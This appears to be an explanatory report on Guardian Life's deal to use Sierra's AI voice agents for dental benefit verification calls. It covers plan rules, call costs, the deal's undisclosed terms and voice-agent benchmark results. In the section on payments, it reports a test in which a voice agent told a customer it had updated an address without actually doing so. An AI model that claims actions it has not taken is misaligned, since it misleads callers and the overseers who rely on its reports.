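# Guardian's agreement to use Sierra's AI agents for one million dental calls a year

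## What a dental benefit verification call is

On 5 November 2026, the US insurer Guardian Life announced a multi-year agreement with the startup Sierra, according to *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Under the agreement, Guardian will use Sierra's AI agents for about one million dental benefit verification calls a year, and for payments and questions about claim status. An AI agent here is software built on language models that converses with a caller, looks up records and takes actions in a company's systems.

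In a dental benefit verification call, a dental office (which insurers call the "provider") phones the insurer before treating a patient to find out what the patient's plan will pay for a procedure and what limits apply. The caller usually works at the front desk or in billing, although AI agents have started to phone insurers too, according to Insurance Business' *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief* (2026). The office needs the answer to quote the patient a price, and if the answer is wrong, the patient may get an unexpected bill weeks later.

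### How US dental cover works

Many Americans get dental coverage through an employer, under a plan separate from their medical insurance. Unlike medical insurance, which usually limits how much the patient spends in a year, a dental plan usually limits how much the plan pays, so a patient who needs a lot of work pays for everything above that limit.

For example, Guardian's *Your Group Insurance Plan* (2024) sets out the dental cover of employees at Santa Clara University in California. Each member (a person the plan covers) has a $25 deductible, the amount they must pay each year before the plan contributes. The deductible does not apply to preventive services such as check-ups and cleanings.

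After the deductible, the plan pays a percentage that depends on the type of procedure and on whether the dentist belongs to Guardian's network, a group of dentists who have agreed to discounted fees. It pays 100% for preventive services either way. For basic services, such as fillings, it pays 100% inside the network and 80% outside it. For major services, such as crowns, it pays 60% inside the network and 50% outside it. The member pays the rest. A member who goes outside the network also pays whatever the dentist charges above the level Guardian treats as typical for the area.

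The annual maximum is the most the plan will pay for one person in a year. Santa Clara's is $3,500 and resets on 1 January, with a separate lifetime maximum of $3,000 for orthodontics. A patient's actual limit can be higher than the published figure. A member who received no more than $1,000 in benefits in one year can carry $500 into the next, plus a further $750 if they saw only network dentists. Someone at the insurer has to look up each patient's balance.

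Plans also limit when and how often they pay. During a waiting period at the start of a member's cover, the plan pays nothing for certain services. Santa Clara employees who enrol late wait 6 months for basic services, 12 for major ones and 24 for orthodontics. Frequency limits restrict how often the plan pays for the same service: four cleanings in a calendar year, one full set of X-rays every 60 months, and sealants once per tooth every 24 months for patients under 16. Different services can count toward the same limit, so a maintenance visit for gum disease uses up one of the four cleanings.

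Expensive repairs have similar limits on replacement. The Santa Clara plan pays for a crown once per tooth every five years, and it generally pays for a replacement only if the old crown is at least five years old and damaged beyond repair. Guardian also bases its payment on the least expensive treatment that would work, even if the dentist and patient choose a different one.

Another employer's Guardian plan can differ in every one of these numbers. Guardian explains in a notice at the front of the document that the university pays claims from its own funds and that Guardian only administers the plan. Two patients with Guardian cards may have different deductibles, percentages and waiting periods, so an office cannot learn Guardian's terms once and apply them to everybody. This is a large part of why offices keep asking the insurer the same kinds of question.

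### Four kinds of question

The narrowest question is eligibility, meaning whether the patient's coverage is active on a given date. An office asks it when booking an appointment and often again just before the visit, because a patient who has changed jobs may have lost coverage in between. At Santa Clara, coverage ends on the last day of the month in which a member stops qualifying.

Benefit verification goes further by establishing what the plan will pay for a given procedure. The dental office asks before treatment, once the dentist has a procedure in mind. Members also ask, because they are responsible for the bill. To answer, the insurer needs the plan's terms and the patient's history under the plan, including the money already spent this year and the dates of earlier work.

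A predetermination is a written estimate from the insurer, also made before treatment. The dentist submits the proposed treatment much like a claim, with X-rays, chart notes and photographs. In a tip sheet for members, Guardian (2022) recommends one for any treatment over $300, such as a crown, root canal or bridge. Somebody has to look at this evidence, which a phone call cannot provide, to decide whether the plan covers the treatment. The Santa Clara plan, for example, pays for a crown only when decay or missing tooth structure makes it necessary and a filling would not restore the tooth.

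Dental offices ask about claim status after treatment, once they have sent the bill, to find out whether the insurer has received it, is still reviewing it, has paid it or has denied it. Under the Santa Clara plan, Guardian allows itself 30 days to review a claim and up to 60 more if it needs further information, such as an X-ray the office forgot to attach. An office that has heard nothing has good reason to follow up, since a missing document can delay payment.

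Guardian's million calls are benefit verification calls. They involve looking up information and applying sometimes intricate plan rules to it, but nobody has to judge whether a tooth needs a crown.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a dentist proposes a crown on a molar and the office phones the patient's insurer. DentalBase and Superdial's *Benefits Verification Has an Automation Gap. Here's How to Close It* describe much the same first steps. Both companies sell software for this work. Before dialling, the employee opens the patient's record and collects the group number, the subscriber's name and ID, and the patient's date of birth and relationship to the subscriber, who is the person whose job provides the family's cover.

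The call usually reaches an interactive voice response (IVR) system, an older kind of automated phone system that uses fixed menus and scripted prompts. The caller chooses the option for providers and enters the dentist's national provider identifier (a number US healthcare providers use in billing) and the office's tax number. The insurer asks for these numbers because it is about to disclose a patient's health information. Some menus can read out basic facts, but the caller has to wait on hold for an employee to get anything more detailed.

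Once connected, the caller identifies the patient and asks about eligibility, meaning whether the coverage is active and from what date. The caller then asks for the deductible and how much of it the patient has met, followed by the annual maximum and how much of it remains.

The questions about the crown itself take more care. The caller asks which class of service the plan puts crowns in, what percentage it pays, whether a waiting period still applies, how often it will pay for a crown on the same tooth, and when the insurer's records show that tooth last had one. If the dentist uses a material more expensive than noble metal, the Santa Clara plan pays only what it would have paid towards a noble metal crown. Guardian treats the day the dentist prepares the tooth as the date of service, so a crown begun in December and fitted in January counts against the earlier year's maximum.

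If the patient has a second plan, perhaps through a spouse, the office also has to know which one pays first. For a child whose parents live together and both have coverage, the Santa Clara rule is that the plan of the parent whose birthday falls earlier in the year pays first. If the parents are separated, the order depends on custody and court orders.

The call ends with a warning that the information does not guarantee payment. Guardian tells Santa Clara members that even the amount in a written pre-treatment review is an estimate, which can change with how much of the patient's maximum remains, whether the dentist is in the network and whether the patient is still covered. The remaining maximum is the least stable of these, because an insurer can subtract only the claims it has received, and Santa Clara members have 15 months to submit a claim. If the patient had a root canal at another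 office last month, the balance the caller hears may not reflect it yet.

The caller then types the answers into the patient's record, usually with a reference number for the call. Most of this information is already in the insurer's systems before the call, except for any unbilled treatment.

### What a missing detail costs the patient

An invented case shows the sums involved. A crown costs $1,200. The patient's plan has a $50 deductible, which the patient has not yet paid, and covers crowns at 50%. The patient has $400 of the annual maximum left. The plan subtracts the deductible from the fee, applies the percentage and then pays that amount or the remaining maximum, whichever is smaller:

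50% × ($1,200 − $50) = $575, which is more than $400, so the plan pays $400.

The patient owes the other $800. If the office had already had the deductible on file, and had learned from the insurer only that the cover was active and paid 50%, it would have quoted $625, and the patient would later have received a bill for another $175.

| Facts in the insurer's records | Plan pays | Patient pays |
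|---|---|---|
| Active cover, 50% for crowns, plenty of the maximum left | $575 | $625 |
| The same, with $400 of the maximum left | $400 | $800 |
| The same, with a crown on that tooth three years ago and a five-year replacement limit | $0 | $1,200 |

The replacement limit affects the patient's bill the most, because it removes the plan's share altogether. A waiting period with a month left would do the same. The answer "active, 50%" is accurate but leaves out these limits, and a patient who hears a price based on it has no way of knowing that.

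The fuller answer can also change the patient's decision. If the crown is not urgent and the maximum resets in January, waiting until then would bring the patient's share back down to $625, even with a new deductible.

### Why offices still phone

Dental offices have been able to check a patient's coverage electronically, instead of calling, for years. The office's software sends the insurer a question about the coverage, called a 270, and the insurer's computers return an answer, called a 271. This exchange, known as the 270/271 transaction, is governed by the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the US law behind the standards for electronic health insurance data. Insurers also run web portals where an office employee can sign in and look the patient up.

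In ADA News' *Benefit verification drives increased administrative spending in dental offices*, Mark Moats, who chairs the American Dental Association's council on dental benefits, explained that the automated 271 reply often does not give offices enough information to rely on. Moats described portals as their main fallback. Portals also take time, because each insurer designs its own and the requirements and formats vary. If a portal does not settle the matter either, the office phones the insurer. Superdial, which sells AI callers and so has an interest in the point, mentions insurers whose electronic reply amounts to an instruction to contact them.

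CAQH, a healthcare industry alliance, writes operating rules that specify what a 271 should contain, and a recent revision gives a good idea of what has been missing. CAQH's *Updated Rule Webinar* (2025) presented the revision that July. The previous version required answers about specific procedures in only four categories: physical therapy, occupational therapy, surgery and imaging. The revision raises the number to 33 and adds the codes that dentists use for their procedures. For dental categories, the reply must now give frequency limits, waiting periods, age restrictions, the maximum and the amount remaining. These are largely the questions that the office in the example had to ask by phone. The revision also requires insurers to report the remaining benefit for crowns, so they must now disclose the $400 the patient had left, which the older version did not require.

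Even a reply that meets the new rule may not show whether the plan will pay for the crown. The reply can state that the plan pays once in five years, but the office also needs the date of the last crown on that tooth, and CAQH's summary of the required dental details does not include treatment history. Publishing a rule also does not mean that insurers have put it into their systems. In July 2025 CAQH described the revision as available for adoption, but a federal advisory committee had recommended the earlier version for national use.

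CAQH also runs the main survey of how offices and insurers exchange this information, the CAQH Index. The organisation renamed itself DataSpring in June 2026 and was still collecting dental offices' answers for the next edition that summer, according to ADA News' *DataSpring, powered by CAQH, seeks dental providers for 2026 index* (2026), so the newest results are from the 2025 edition, which uses 2024 data. CAQH (2025) put the fully electronic share of dental eligibility and benefit verifications at 80%, down from 82% a year earlier, compared with 96% for medical verifications. CAQH links the weak year in dentistry to the February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which disrupted electronic insurance transactions across the country. Only 23% of dental claim status inquiries were fully electronic, down from 28% the year before.

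Phone calls matter more than an 80% share might suggest. In the previous edition, CAQH attributed 15% of dental verifications to portals and phone menus, and just 3% to phone conversations, mail, fax and email combined. But CAQH puts eligibility and benefit verification in one category, so an instant check that a patient's cover is active counts the same as a full account of what the plan will pay for a crown. It also counts transactions, so an office that sends a 270, finds the reply lacks detail and then phones is counted once under each method. The dental industry handled 5.2 billion administrative transactions of all kinds in 2024, so even a small percentage of the verifications among them is a large number of calls.

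The calls are also expensive relative to their number. CAQH publishes the 2025 edition's detailed findings on individual transactions, including cost and time, only in Index Pro, which it sells for $899. The free report gives average costs only for medical providers, across all types of transaction. Over the last three editions, these averages ranged from $7.19 to $8.03 for a manual transaction and from $2.65 to $3.45 for an electronic one.

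By a rough estimate from the totals in the 2024 edition, the average non-electronic dental check costs about three times as much as an electronic one. ADA News reported that the industry spent $2.1 billion on eligibility and benefit verification in 2023, 15% more than the year before, and could have saved $580 million by making every check electronic. The total would then have been $1.52 billion, with about $270 million of it going to the 18% of checks that were made through portals, phone menus or people. Those checks actually cost $580 million more than that, or about $850 million. A call to a person probably costs more than the non-electronic average, since most non-electronic checks go through portals and phone menus.

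Most of the manual work and time falls on dental offices, according to ADA News. A shorter wait on an insurer's phone line would therefore save money for both the offices and the insurer, though the offices would still have to make the call.

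## What Guardian and Sierra announced in November 2026

Both companies presented the agreement as a way to shorten waiting times. On Thursday 5 November 2026, Guardian published a press release headed "Guardian partners with Sierra to simplify service interactions and enhance customer experiences". In its list of releases, Guardian describes the agreement as a "multi-year, strategic partnership" that combines Sierra's software with Guardian's own efforts to improve what it offers customers. Dina reported that the work covers roughly a million benefit verification calls a year, along with payments and claim status questions.

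Bret Taylor, Sierra's chief executive, explained the agreement by saying that nobody should have to wait on hold to check a claim or confirm dental benefits. Michael Prestileo, Guardian's chief strategy officer, said the agreement would let employees focus on cases where "human judgment and connection matter most".

Taylor's reason fits the calls well. An office that phones about a crown waits because every Guardian employee is busy with other callers, and software that can take many calls at once would avoid that queue. Prestileo's reason is harder to assess, since Dina doesn't report how many employees answer these calls now or what they would do instead. Neither executive mentioned accuracy in the remarks Dina quotes, though a wrong answer can cost a patient far more than a slow one. In the crown example, an office that never heard about the replacement limit would have quoted $575 too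 little.

### What the million calls are

Dina's headline describes the handover of calls in the present tense, but the article says Guardian "will use" the agents. By 23 November, Stanciuc (2026) had written in *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* that Guardian had "recently handed" Sierra a million dental calls a year. Neither journalist gives a start date or reports that a Sierra agent has answered a Guardian call.

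Sierra named Guardian as a customer the same day. *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), a blog post by Sierra's two founders, lists Guardian among its examples of old, heavily regulated companies that are adopting AI quickly. This is weak evidence that the agents had started work, because a company that had only signed a contract could also appear on the list.

Sierra's work for other customers suggests roughly when Guardian's first calls might come. In a May 2026 post about an earlier funding round, Sierra wrote that the retailer Nordstrom launched a voice agent in five weeks, the health insurer Cigna in eight and the telecoms company Singtel in ten. If work at Guardian began on the day of the announcement and went at the same pace, the first calls would come between 10 December and the middle of January. Guardian may have started earlier. It may also begin with a small share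 of calls, in which case the first year's total would fall well short of a million.

The one million calls could be the number Guardian receives today or the number it hopes the agents will eventually take. Dina does not specify, but describes the work as some of Guardian's busiest, which suggests the figure counts existing calls. It covers only benefit verification. Dina gives no volume for the additional calls about payments and claim status.

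A million calls a year is about 4,000 every working day, or roughly one a year for every seven people with Guardian dental cover. The second figure is based on a 2022 count of over 7 million members, which Guardian gives on a page for dentists new to its network.

A million calls a year is more than industry averages would suggest. In CAQH's survey, phone conversations, mail, fax and email together made up 3% of dental verifications. If the same were true of Guardian, a million phone conversations would imply at least 33 million verifications a year, or nearly five per member, and most people do not visit a dentist that often. Offices sometimes check the same patient twice, and they may phone Guardian more than they phone other insurers. The million may also include calls that CAQH would not count as conversations between an office and an employee, such as those from members or those Guardian's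 phone menu already answers. An AI agent may give callers better answers than the phone menu does, but taking over those calls does not free an employee.

It is also unknown how many of the million calls the agents are meant to finish without help. Guardian could count a call as one of the million even if the agent only identified the patient and then passed the caller to an employee. Sierra reports resolution rates of over 70% at Singtel. If Guardian's agents only just matched that, they would leave close to 300,000 benefit calls a year unresolved, and many of those callers would presumably still need an employee. The comparison is loose because questions about phone contracts are not much like questions about replacing a crown.

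### Who will be calling

Dina does not say whether the callers are dental offices, members or both. "Benefit verification" is the industry's term for a task dental offices do, so offices probably make most of the million calls. But Guardian's release is about "customers", which normally means members and their employers. Taylor's remark about waiting on hold could apply to any caller.

Santa Clara University's *Guardian Employee Benefits Hotline*, a page of instructions for the university's employees, describes Guardian's existing phone menu. Callers first identify themselves as employees, healthcare providers, employers or brokers, then indicate whether they are calling about dental cover. Guardian could therefore send only dental offices, or only members, to Sierra's agents without giving out a new phone number.

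Dina also does not specify whether "payments" means looking up payments or taking them, which carry different risks. A dental office that phones about a payment usually wants to know when Guardian will pay a claim or why it paid less than expected. An employer or an individual customer might want to pay a premium. Stanciuc reports that Sierra's agents can now take card payments through the payments company Stripe, so Sierra can support that kind of call as well.

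Some of the callers may be AI agents too. Insurance Business reported that Guardian's technology chief had warned of this four weeks before the announcement.

### What the companies did not disclose

Guardian shared no targets or financial terms, according to Dina. Without a target for waiting times or a figure for current waits, nobody outside the two companies will be able to tell whether the agreement has achieved its stated aim of faster answers. Nor will they be able to judge the agent's accuracy. An insurer could measure accuracy by comparing what the agent told an office with what the plan later paid, but Dina does not report any intention to do so.

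The price is unknown too. Sierra says it charges for outcomes, such as a resolved problem, so the definition of an outcome is one of the most important terms in any contract with it. For example, a dental office might learn that a patient's cover is active, but not that the plan has a waiting period for crowns. Neither company has published the wording that determines whether Guardian would owe Sierra money for that call.

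Dina and Stanciuc describe the Sierra agreement as "multi-year" without giving its exact length. When Guardian signed an agreement with the Indian technology company HCLTech in July, its law firm, Morgan Lewis (2026), announced a seven-year term. Dina and Stanciuc also give no staffing figures for the Sierra agreement and do not report who would bear the cost if an agent gave a wrong answer, or how a caller could reach a human employee.

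### Guardian

The Guardian Life Insurance Company of America was founded in 1860 and is based in New York. It sells life, disability and dental insurance, along with other workplace benefits, retirement products and wealth management. Guardian (2026) reported that in 2025 it collected $13.5 billion in premiums, 7% more than the year before, and provided $7 billion in benefits. Its operating income was a record $2.5 billion. It ended the year with $93.8 billion in assets and $83.8 billion in liabilities.

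Guardian is a mutual company, so its policyholders own it and it has no shareholders. It distributes part of its surplus to holders of "participating" policies, which carry a right to dividends. Guardian's *2026 dividend announcement* (2025) put the amount for 2026 at $1.7 billion and said the company had paid a dividend every year since 1868. If the AI agents save money, Guardian can pass the savings on through dividends or lower premiums, or keep them as capital. Because Guardian has no stock market investors to question it about the agreement every quarter, any later figures will probably be ones that Guardian or Sierra chooses to release.

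In 2022, Guardian's dental members belonged to plans at more than 60,000 companies. Terms differ between employers, and a dental office may see patients from dozens of them, which helps explain the volume of calls.

Guardian had automated part of its customer service before it signed with Sierra. The Santa Clara hotline accepts spoken answers and asks for the plan number before it connects the caller to a representative. Dental offices can look up patients on a web portal, Guardian Anytime. A flyer for members from Guardian (2025) offers a 24-hour virtual assistant as well as live representatives. Sierra's agents will therefore take over from both people and older software, and the gain from each call will depend on which would otherwise have answered it.

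Guardian says J.D. Power, a firm that rates customer service, recognized it in 2025 for "An Outstanding Customer Service Experience" in phone support, so its phone service was not obviously failing. However, Guardian does not say which of its phone lines J.D. Power assessed, and the award does not show how long dental offices spent on hold.

### Sierra

Bret Taylor and Clay Bavor founded Sierra in 2023, according to CMSWire's *Sierra buys Takeoff, launches Horizon agent platform*, and launched it publicly in February 2024. The company builds AI agents that answer calls and messages for large businesses.

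Taylor began his career at Google, where he co-created Google Maps, according to *Bret Taylor*, a profile on Sierra's website. He was later Facebook's chief technology officer, founded the software company Quip and became co-chief executive of Salesforce, which sells customer service software and now competes with Sierra. He also chairs OpenAI's board. Bavor spent 18 years at Google, where he started and led Google Labs, according to the introduction to Sequoia Capital's *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful*.

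Sierra has grown quickly. In May 2026 it said that it had worked with just four "design partners" a couple of years earlier and that its customers now included over 40% of the Fortune 50, the 50 American companies with the highest revenue. By early November the figure was 46%, or 23 companies. Its customers include other large financial firms, such as JPMorganChase, Wells Fargo and Prudential Financial. The percentage does not show how many calls the agents answer, because a company can count as a customer however little work it gives to Sierra.

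Sierra's annual recurring revenue passed $400 million in the last week of October. This is the amount the company would take in over a year if its current business continued unchanged, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than what the company has actually earned. Sierra added more than $150 million of the total in its third quarter, which it says is more than it added in all of the previous year.

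Sierra's valuation has risen even faster. In May, it raised $950 million at a valuation of over $15 billion, which Stanciuc puts at $15.8 billion. On 23 November, it announced that it was raising another $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, in a round led by investment firms Greenoaks and Lightspeed Venture Partners. The new valuation is about 75 times Sierra's annual recurring revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect the company to keep growing fast. For Guardian, the new money lowers the risk that Sierra, a young company, runs out of cash before their multi-year contract ends.

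Most of what Guardian is buying appears to be close to Sierra's standard product. On its page for healthcare companies, Sierra offers agents that replace phone menus, report claim status and explain bills. It also mentions eligibility verification, but as part of helping new members enrol. A dental office asking about the replacement limit on a crown needs much more detail than that, so benefit verification may require the most custom work.

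### Guardian's other AI agreements

Dina counted the Sierra agreement as Guardian's third AI deal in a year, after deals with Avantos in February and HCLTech in July. The number is higher according to the companies' own announcements.

| Date | Company | What the agreement covers |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2026 | HCLTech | AI tools for building, testing and supporting Guardian's software |
| 26 February 2026 | Avantos | Software for Guardian's financial advisers, plus an investment by Guardian |
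| Between December 2025 and April 2026 (estimate) | SuperDial | AI agents that phone dental offices to check directory details |
| July 2026 | HCLTech | A seven-year expansion, including the transfer of nearly 2,000 employees |
| 5 November 2026 | Sierra | AI agents for dental benefit calls, payments and claim status |

In January, HCLTech (2026) announced a multi-year partnership that would bring its AI software, AI Force, to Guardian's technology operations. This first agreement is easy to miss because the second expanded it, and Dina may reasonably have treated the two as one relationship.

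SuperDial is a clearer omission. Its undated announcement mentions the dividend Guardian approved on 11 December 2025 and uses Guardian's 2024 accounts, which Guardian had replaced with newer ones by 21 April 2026. The companies therefore probably made the agreement between those dates, within the year Dina was counting. Including it makes Sierra the fourth company on the list and the November agreement the fifth agreement.

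The agreements cover different kinds of work. Avantos sells software that helps financial firms take on and serve clients. Guardian (2026) said in February that its advisers would soon use it to bring client data and tasks into one system, with more AI tools to follow. Guardian also made an early-stage investment of an undisclosed amount in Avantos. The Avantos agreement concerns wealth management, where an adviser stands between the software and the client, so it offers little guide to how an AI agent will perform when it speaks directly to a dental office.

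The SuperDial agreement is much closer to the Sierra one, since both use AI voice agents for routine calls between Guardian and dental offices. SuperDial's agents call offices to check whether their addresses, phone numbers and network status are still correct, while Sierra's will answer incoming calls.

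## How a Sierra agent handles a phone call, and how reliable such agents are

Sierra has published a good deal about how its agents work in general, but neither company has described the agent that will answer Guardian's phones. Dina reports only which kinds of call it will cover. Still, to handle the crown call described earlier, any agent would have to hear the caller correctly, check who is calling, look up the right records and recognise when an employee should take over.

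### Hearing the caller

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis calls some voice agents "cascaded" systems in its *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*. In these systems, one model turns the caller's speech into text, a language model determines what to do, and another model turns the reply into speech. Other agents use a speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio without a transcript in between.

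Early cascaded systems were too slow for real-time conversation, according to *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026). But cascaded systems produce text at each stage, which other software can check before the caller hears anything. Sierra uses this design at least some of the time. According to Sierra's *μ-Bench*, the company uses a "constellation" of speech recognition models to cover more than 70 languages, because no single provider is best at all of them. Neither company has said which design Guardian will use.

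Mishearings are most dangerous when the sentence still makes sense. American dentists number adult teeth from 1 to 32, so "thirteen" and "thirty" are both valid tooth numbers. If the office asks about tooth 30 and the agent hears 13, it will check the wrong tooth and may miss a recent crown that rules out payment for a new one, even if every later step works correctly. If the agent repeated the tooth's name as well as its number ("thirty, the lower right first molar"), the caller would have a chance to notice the mistake.

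### Checking who is calling

The agent has to identify the caller before it discloses anything about a patient. In the crown call, it has to get the office's two identification numbers, the patient's date of birth and the subscriber's ID exactly right.

Speech recognition is less reliable at capturing exact values, such as phone numbers and file paths, than its overall accuracy suggests. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports results for two models on 300 workplace recordings containing such values. Both models had a word error rate of about 10%, but one preserved 87% of the exact values and the other 79%. If a call needed four such values and the errors were independent, even the better model would get all four right on the first try only about 58% of the time.

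Dental ID numbers should be easier to recognize than file paths, and software can catch some errors. The last digit of a national provider identifier is a check digit calculated from the others, so a single misheard digit makes the number invalid. Guardian could also let callers type numbers on the phone's keypad, which avoids speech recognition.

A misheard ID usually matches no patient, so the agent has to ask again or transfer the call. Worse, it can match the wrong patient, and the agent then reads out a stranger's benefits. Asking for more details makes this less likely but also gives the agent more to mishear.

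### Looking up the answer

Next, the language model has to turn a question like "we're doing a crown on thirty, what will you pay?" into a request that Guardian's systems can process. It does this with a tool, a function that takes specific inputs and returns data from another system. For the crown, the inputs might be the patient, the procedure code and the tooth number. The tool would return the coverage percentage, the remaining deductible and maximum, any waiting period and the date of the last crown.

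Companies build and run their Sierra agents in *Agent Studio*, where tools form part of "journeys", the procedures an agent follows for different requests. A journey for benefit verification could require the agent to check the caller's identity, then look up the benefits, before giving any answer. *Agent Studio* also has more than 40 ready-made connections to knowledge bases, call centre software and the systems where companies keep their records. Companies can build their own connections to other systems, and an insurer's claims system would probably need one.

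The agent should leave the arithmetic to ordinary code, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. A fixed formula will always return $400 for the crown in the earlier example. Sierra's co-founder, Clay Bavor, described combining language models with structured business logic in this way to Sequoia Capital. Guardian's claims software presumably already applies most of the plan's rules when it pays a claim, so the agent might be able to use the same calculation.

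Guardian's agent will have a much easier job if each employer's terms are in a database than if it has to find them in plan documents like Santa Clara's booklet. In March 2026, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* introduced a test in which models serve customers of a fictional bank by searching 698 documents and then taking the right actions. The best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks, and only 40% when the researchers gave it exactly the documents it needed. By May the best score without that help had risen to 37.4%, according to Barres, one of the researchers behind Sierra's benchmarks. The bank tasks involve more steps than a benefit check, and newer models may do better.

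### Limiting what the agent can say

Sierra's customers can also set guardrails, which are limits on what an agent may say or do. An insurer might forbid its agent from discussing a patient before the identity check, promising that a claim will be paid, or judging whether a tooth needs a crown. Ordinary code can enforce the identity rule by blocking the patient lookup until the caller passes the check. A rule against promising payment is harder to enforce, because a model can word a promise in many ways.

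Bavor told Sequoia Capital that Sierra uses "supervisor" agents to review the work of other agents. A supervisor could, for example, compare the percentage in a draft answer with the percentage the tool returned, and block the answer if they differ. If it compared only those two numbers, it would miss the mix-up between teeth 13 and 30, because the numbers would match.

Checking an answer before the caller hears it can also delay the reply. People who tried different voice agents generally preferred those that replied sooner, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026). Guardian may therefore have to choose between a quicker answer and a more thoroughly checked one.

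### Ending the call or handing it over

After answering, the agent should give the caller a reference number and warn, as an employee would, that the answer does not guarantee payment. Sierra's software can show a trace of each decision, tool call and response, which would help Guardian work out whether a wrong answer came from the lookup or from the wording. Reviewers would still need the recording because, as Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents* warns, a transcript can look complete and still miss what happened. In the tooth example, the transcript would show a caller asking about tooth 13.

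A handoff transfers the call to a human employee. Good reasons for a handoff include repeated failures to identify the caller, a question that needs judgement, and a request for a person. The employee should receive the details the agent has collected so that the caller doesn't have to start again. Sierra can draft help articles based on how employees resolve unusual cases, so that the agent can handle similar cases later. Neither company has said what will trigger a handoff at Guardian.

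Unlike a phone menu, an AI agent lets callers ask for what they want in their own words, in any order, and follow up with a question such as "what if we wait until January?" But it can also give a wrong answer so fluently that nobody notices until Guardian processes the claim, whereas a menu's failures are obvious because the caller ends up on hold.

### What taking a payment adds

Mistakes are harder to undo when an agent takes a payment than when it verifies benefits, because verification only reads records and a payment moves money. An agent that misstates a deductible can correct itself a minute later, but a charge for the wrong amount needs a refund. The agent has to confirm the amount and get the caller's consent, and the software must charge the card only once, even if the line drops and it retries the payment.

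The card industry's security rules forbid merchants to keep a card's security code after the bank has authorised the payment, so the code must stay out of stored recordings and transcripts. In one common solution, the caller types the card details on the keypad and the software sends them straight to the payment company, bypassing the language model. Guardian's agents will handle payment calls, but neither company has said how the agents will protect any card details that callers give.

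Voice agents also sometimes announce actions they have not carried out. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that told a customer it had updated a shipping address without having used the tool to do so. A similar mistake with a premium payment could leave a member without cover. The software could prevent this by blocking any confirmation until the payment company has issued a receipt.

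### How companies build and test Sierra agents

Sierra's *Ghostwriter* is an AI tool that builds agents from a company's existing material. Employees upload written procedures, call transcripts or recorded expert interviews, and Ghostwriter drafts the journeys. It then generates simulated conversations to test each new version and suggests fixes when one fails. Employees can review its work before anything goes live.

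Companies can also build workflows, simulations and supervisors in code, according to Sierra's *Meet Agent Studio*. Sierra's *Agents as a service* describes a tool called Explorer, which searches a live agent's conversations for trends and possible improvements.

Automatically generated tests can miss the same things the agent misses. If Guardian's written procedure didn't mention replacement limits, Ghostwriter might leave them out of both the agent and its tests, and the agent would pass. Past claims would be a more independent test. Guardian could give the agent the records from before a treatment, ask what the plan would pay for it, and compare the answer with what the plan actually paid.

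### τ-bench and pass^k

Sierra also created a widely used test of customer service agents, *τ-bench* (2024). A language model plays a customer with a goal, such as returning an order. The agent has tools for reading and changing records, and a written policy it must follow. At the end of the conversation, software compares the database with the correct final state, so an agent that promises a refund but never issues it fails.

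The benchmark also measures consistency with a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task. If the agent has a probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9^8, or about 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. A dental office that made eight equally difficult calls to such an agent would have about a 57% chance of at least one going wrong.

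According to Sierra, agents based on models such as GPT-4 completed fewer than half of the tasks in 2024, and succeeded on all eight attempts at a task only about 25% of the time. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would do so only 0.4% of the time. The difference suggests that the agents solved some tasks almost every time and failed others almost every time. A company can find consistent failures in testing more easily than occasional ones.

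*Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* describes tasks that Sierra added in 2025, in which the customer also has to do something, such as restart a phone. Other developers can submit results to Sierra's *τ-bench leaderboard*. Independent researchers have also run the tests and found that scores can easily mislead. Princeton HAL dropped one agent set-up from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the set-up's demonstration file contained examples from the test.

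### How voice agents compare with text

The voice version, τ-Voice, uses 278 of the text benchmark's tasks, so researchers can compare voice and text results directly. Of these tasks, 114 are for a shop, 114 for a phone company and 50 for an airline. The simulated caller speaks aloud and sometimes interrupts. The realistic condition adds accents, background noise and gaps in the audio.

In March 2026, Ray and colleagues found that GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text, while voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed between 31% and 51% with clear audio and between 26% and 38% in the realistic condition. Sierra sells voice agents, so it had little reason to exaggerate how much worse the voice models did.

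Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls and blamed the agent for 77 of them. The agent made a reasoning error in 29 calls, misheard something in 26 and made something up in 12. The identity check was the biggest obstacle. Agents often got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out, and could then do nothing else for the caller.

Sierra later reported in a blog post, *τ-voice*, that the best score by a voice model had risen from 30% for a model released in August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. Artificial Analysis gave the same Grok model 52.1%, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. Neither tester has explained the gap, but they may have used different caller voices, since Sierra keeps its official ones private.

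By mid-November 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* was 79.9%, for a model called Phonic 1.

| Model | Tester | τ-Voice tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, in text | Ray and colleagues | 85% |
| Best voice model in March 2026, clear audio | Ray and colleagues | 51% |
| Best voice model in March 2026, realistic audio | Ray and colleagues | 38% |
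| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | Sierra | 67% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | Artificial Analysis | 52.1% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | Artificial Analysis | 71.6% |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra | Artificial Analysis | 74.5% |
| Phonic 1 | Artificial Analysis | 79.9% |

The best voice models are therefore close to the text score from early 2026, although text models have also improved since then. Part of the improvement in voice models comes from better reasoning. GPT-Live-1, for example, passes the difficult parts of a task to a separate language model. It scored 74.5% when that model was GPT-6 Astra and 59.3% when it was the Sol model on a lower reasoning setting, though Artificial Analysis ran each version only once.

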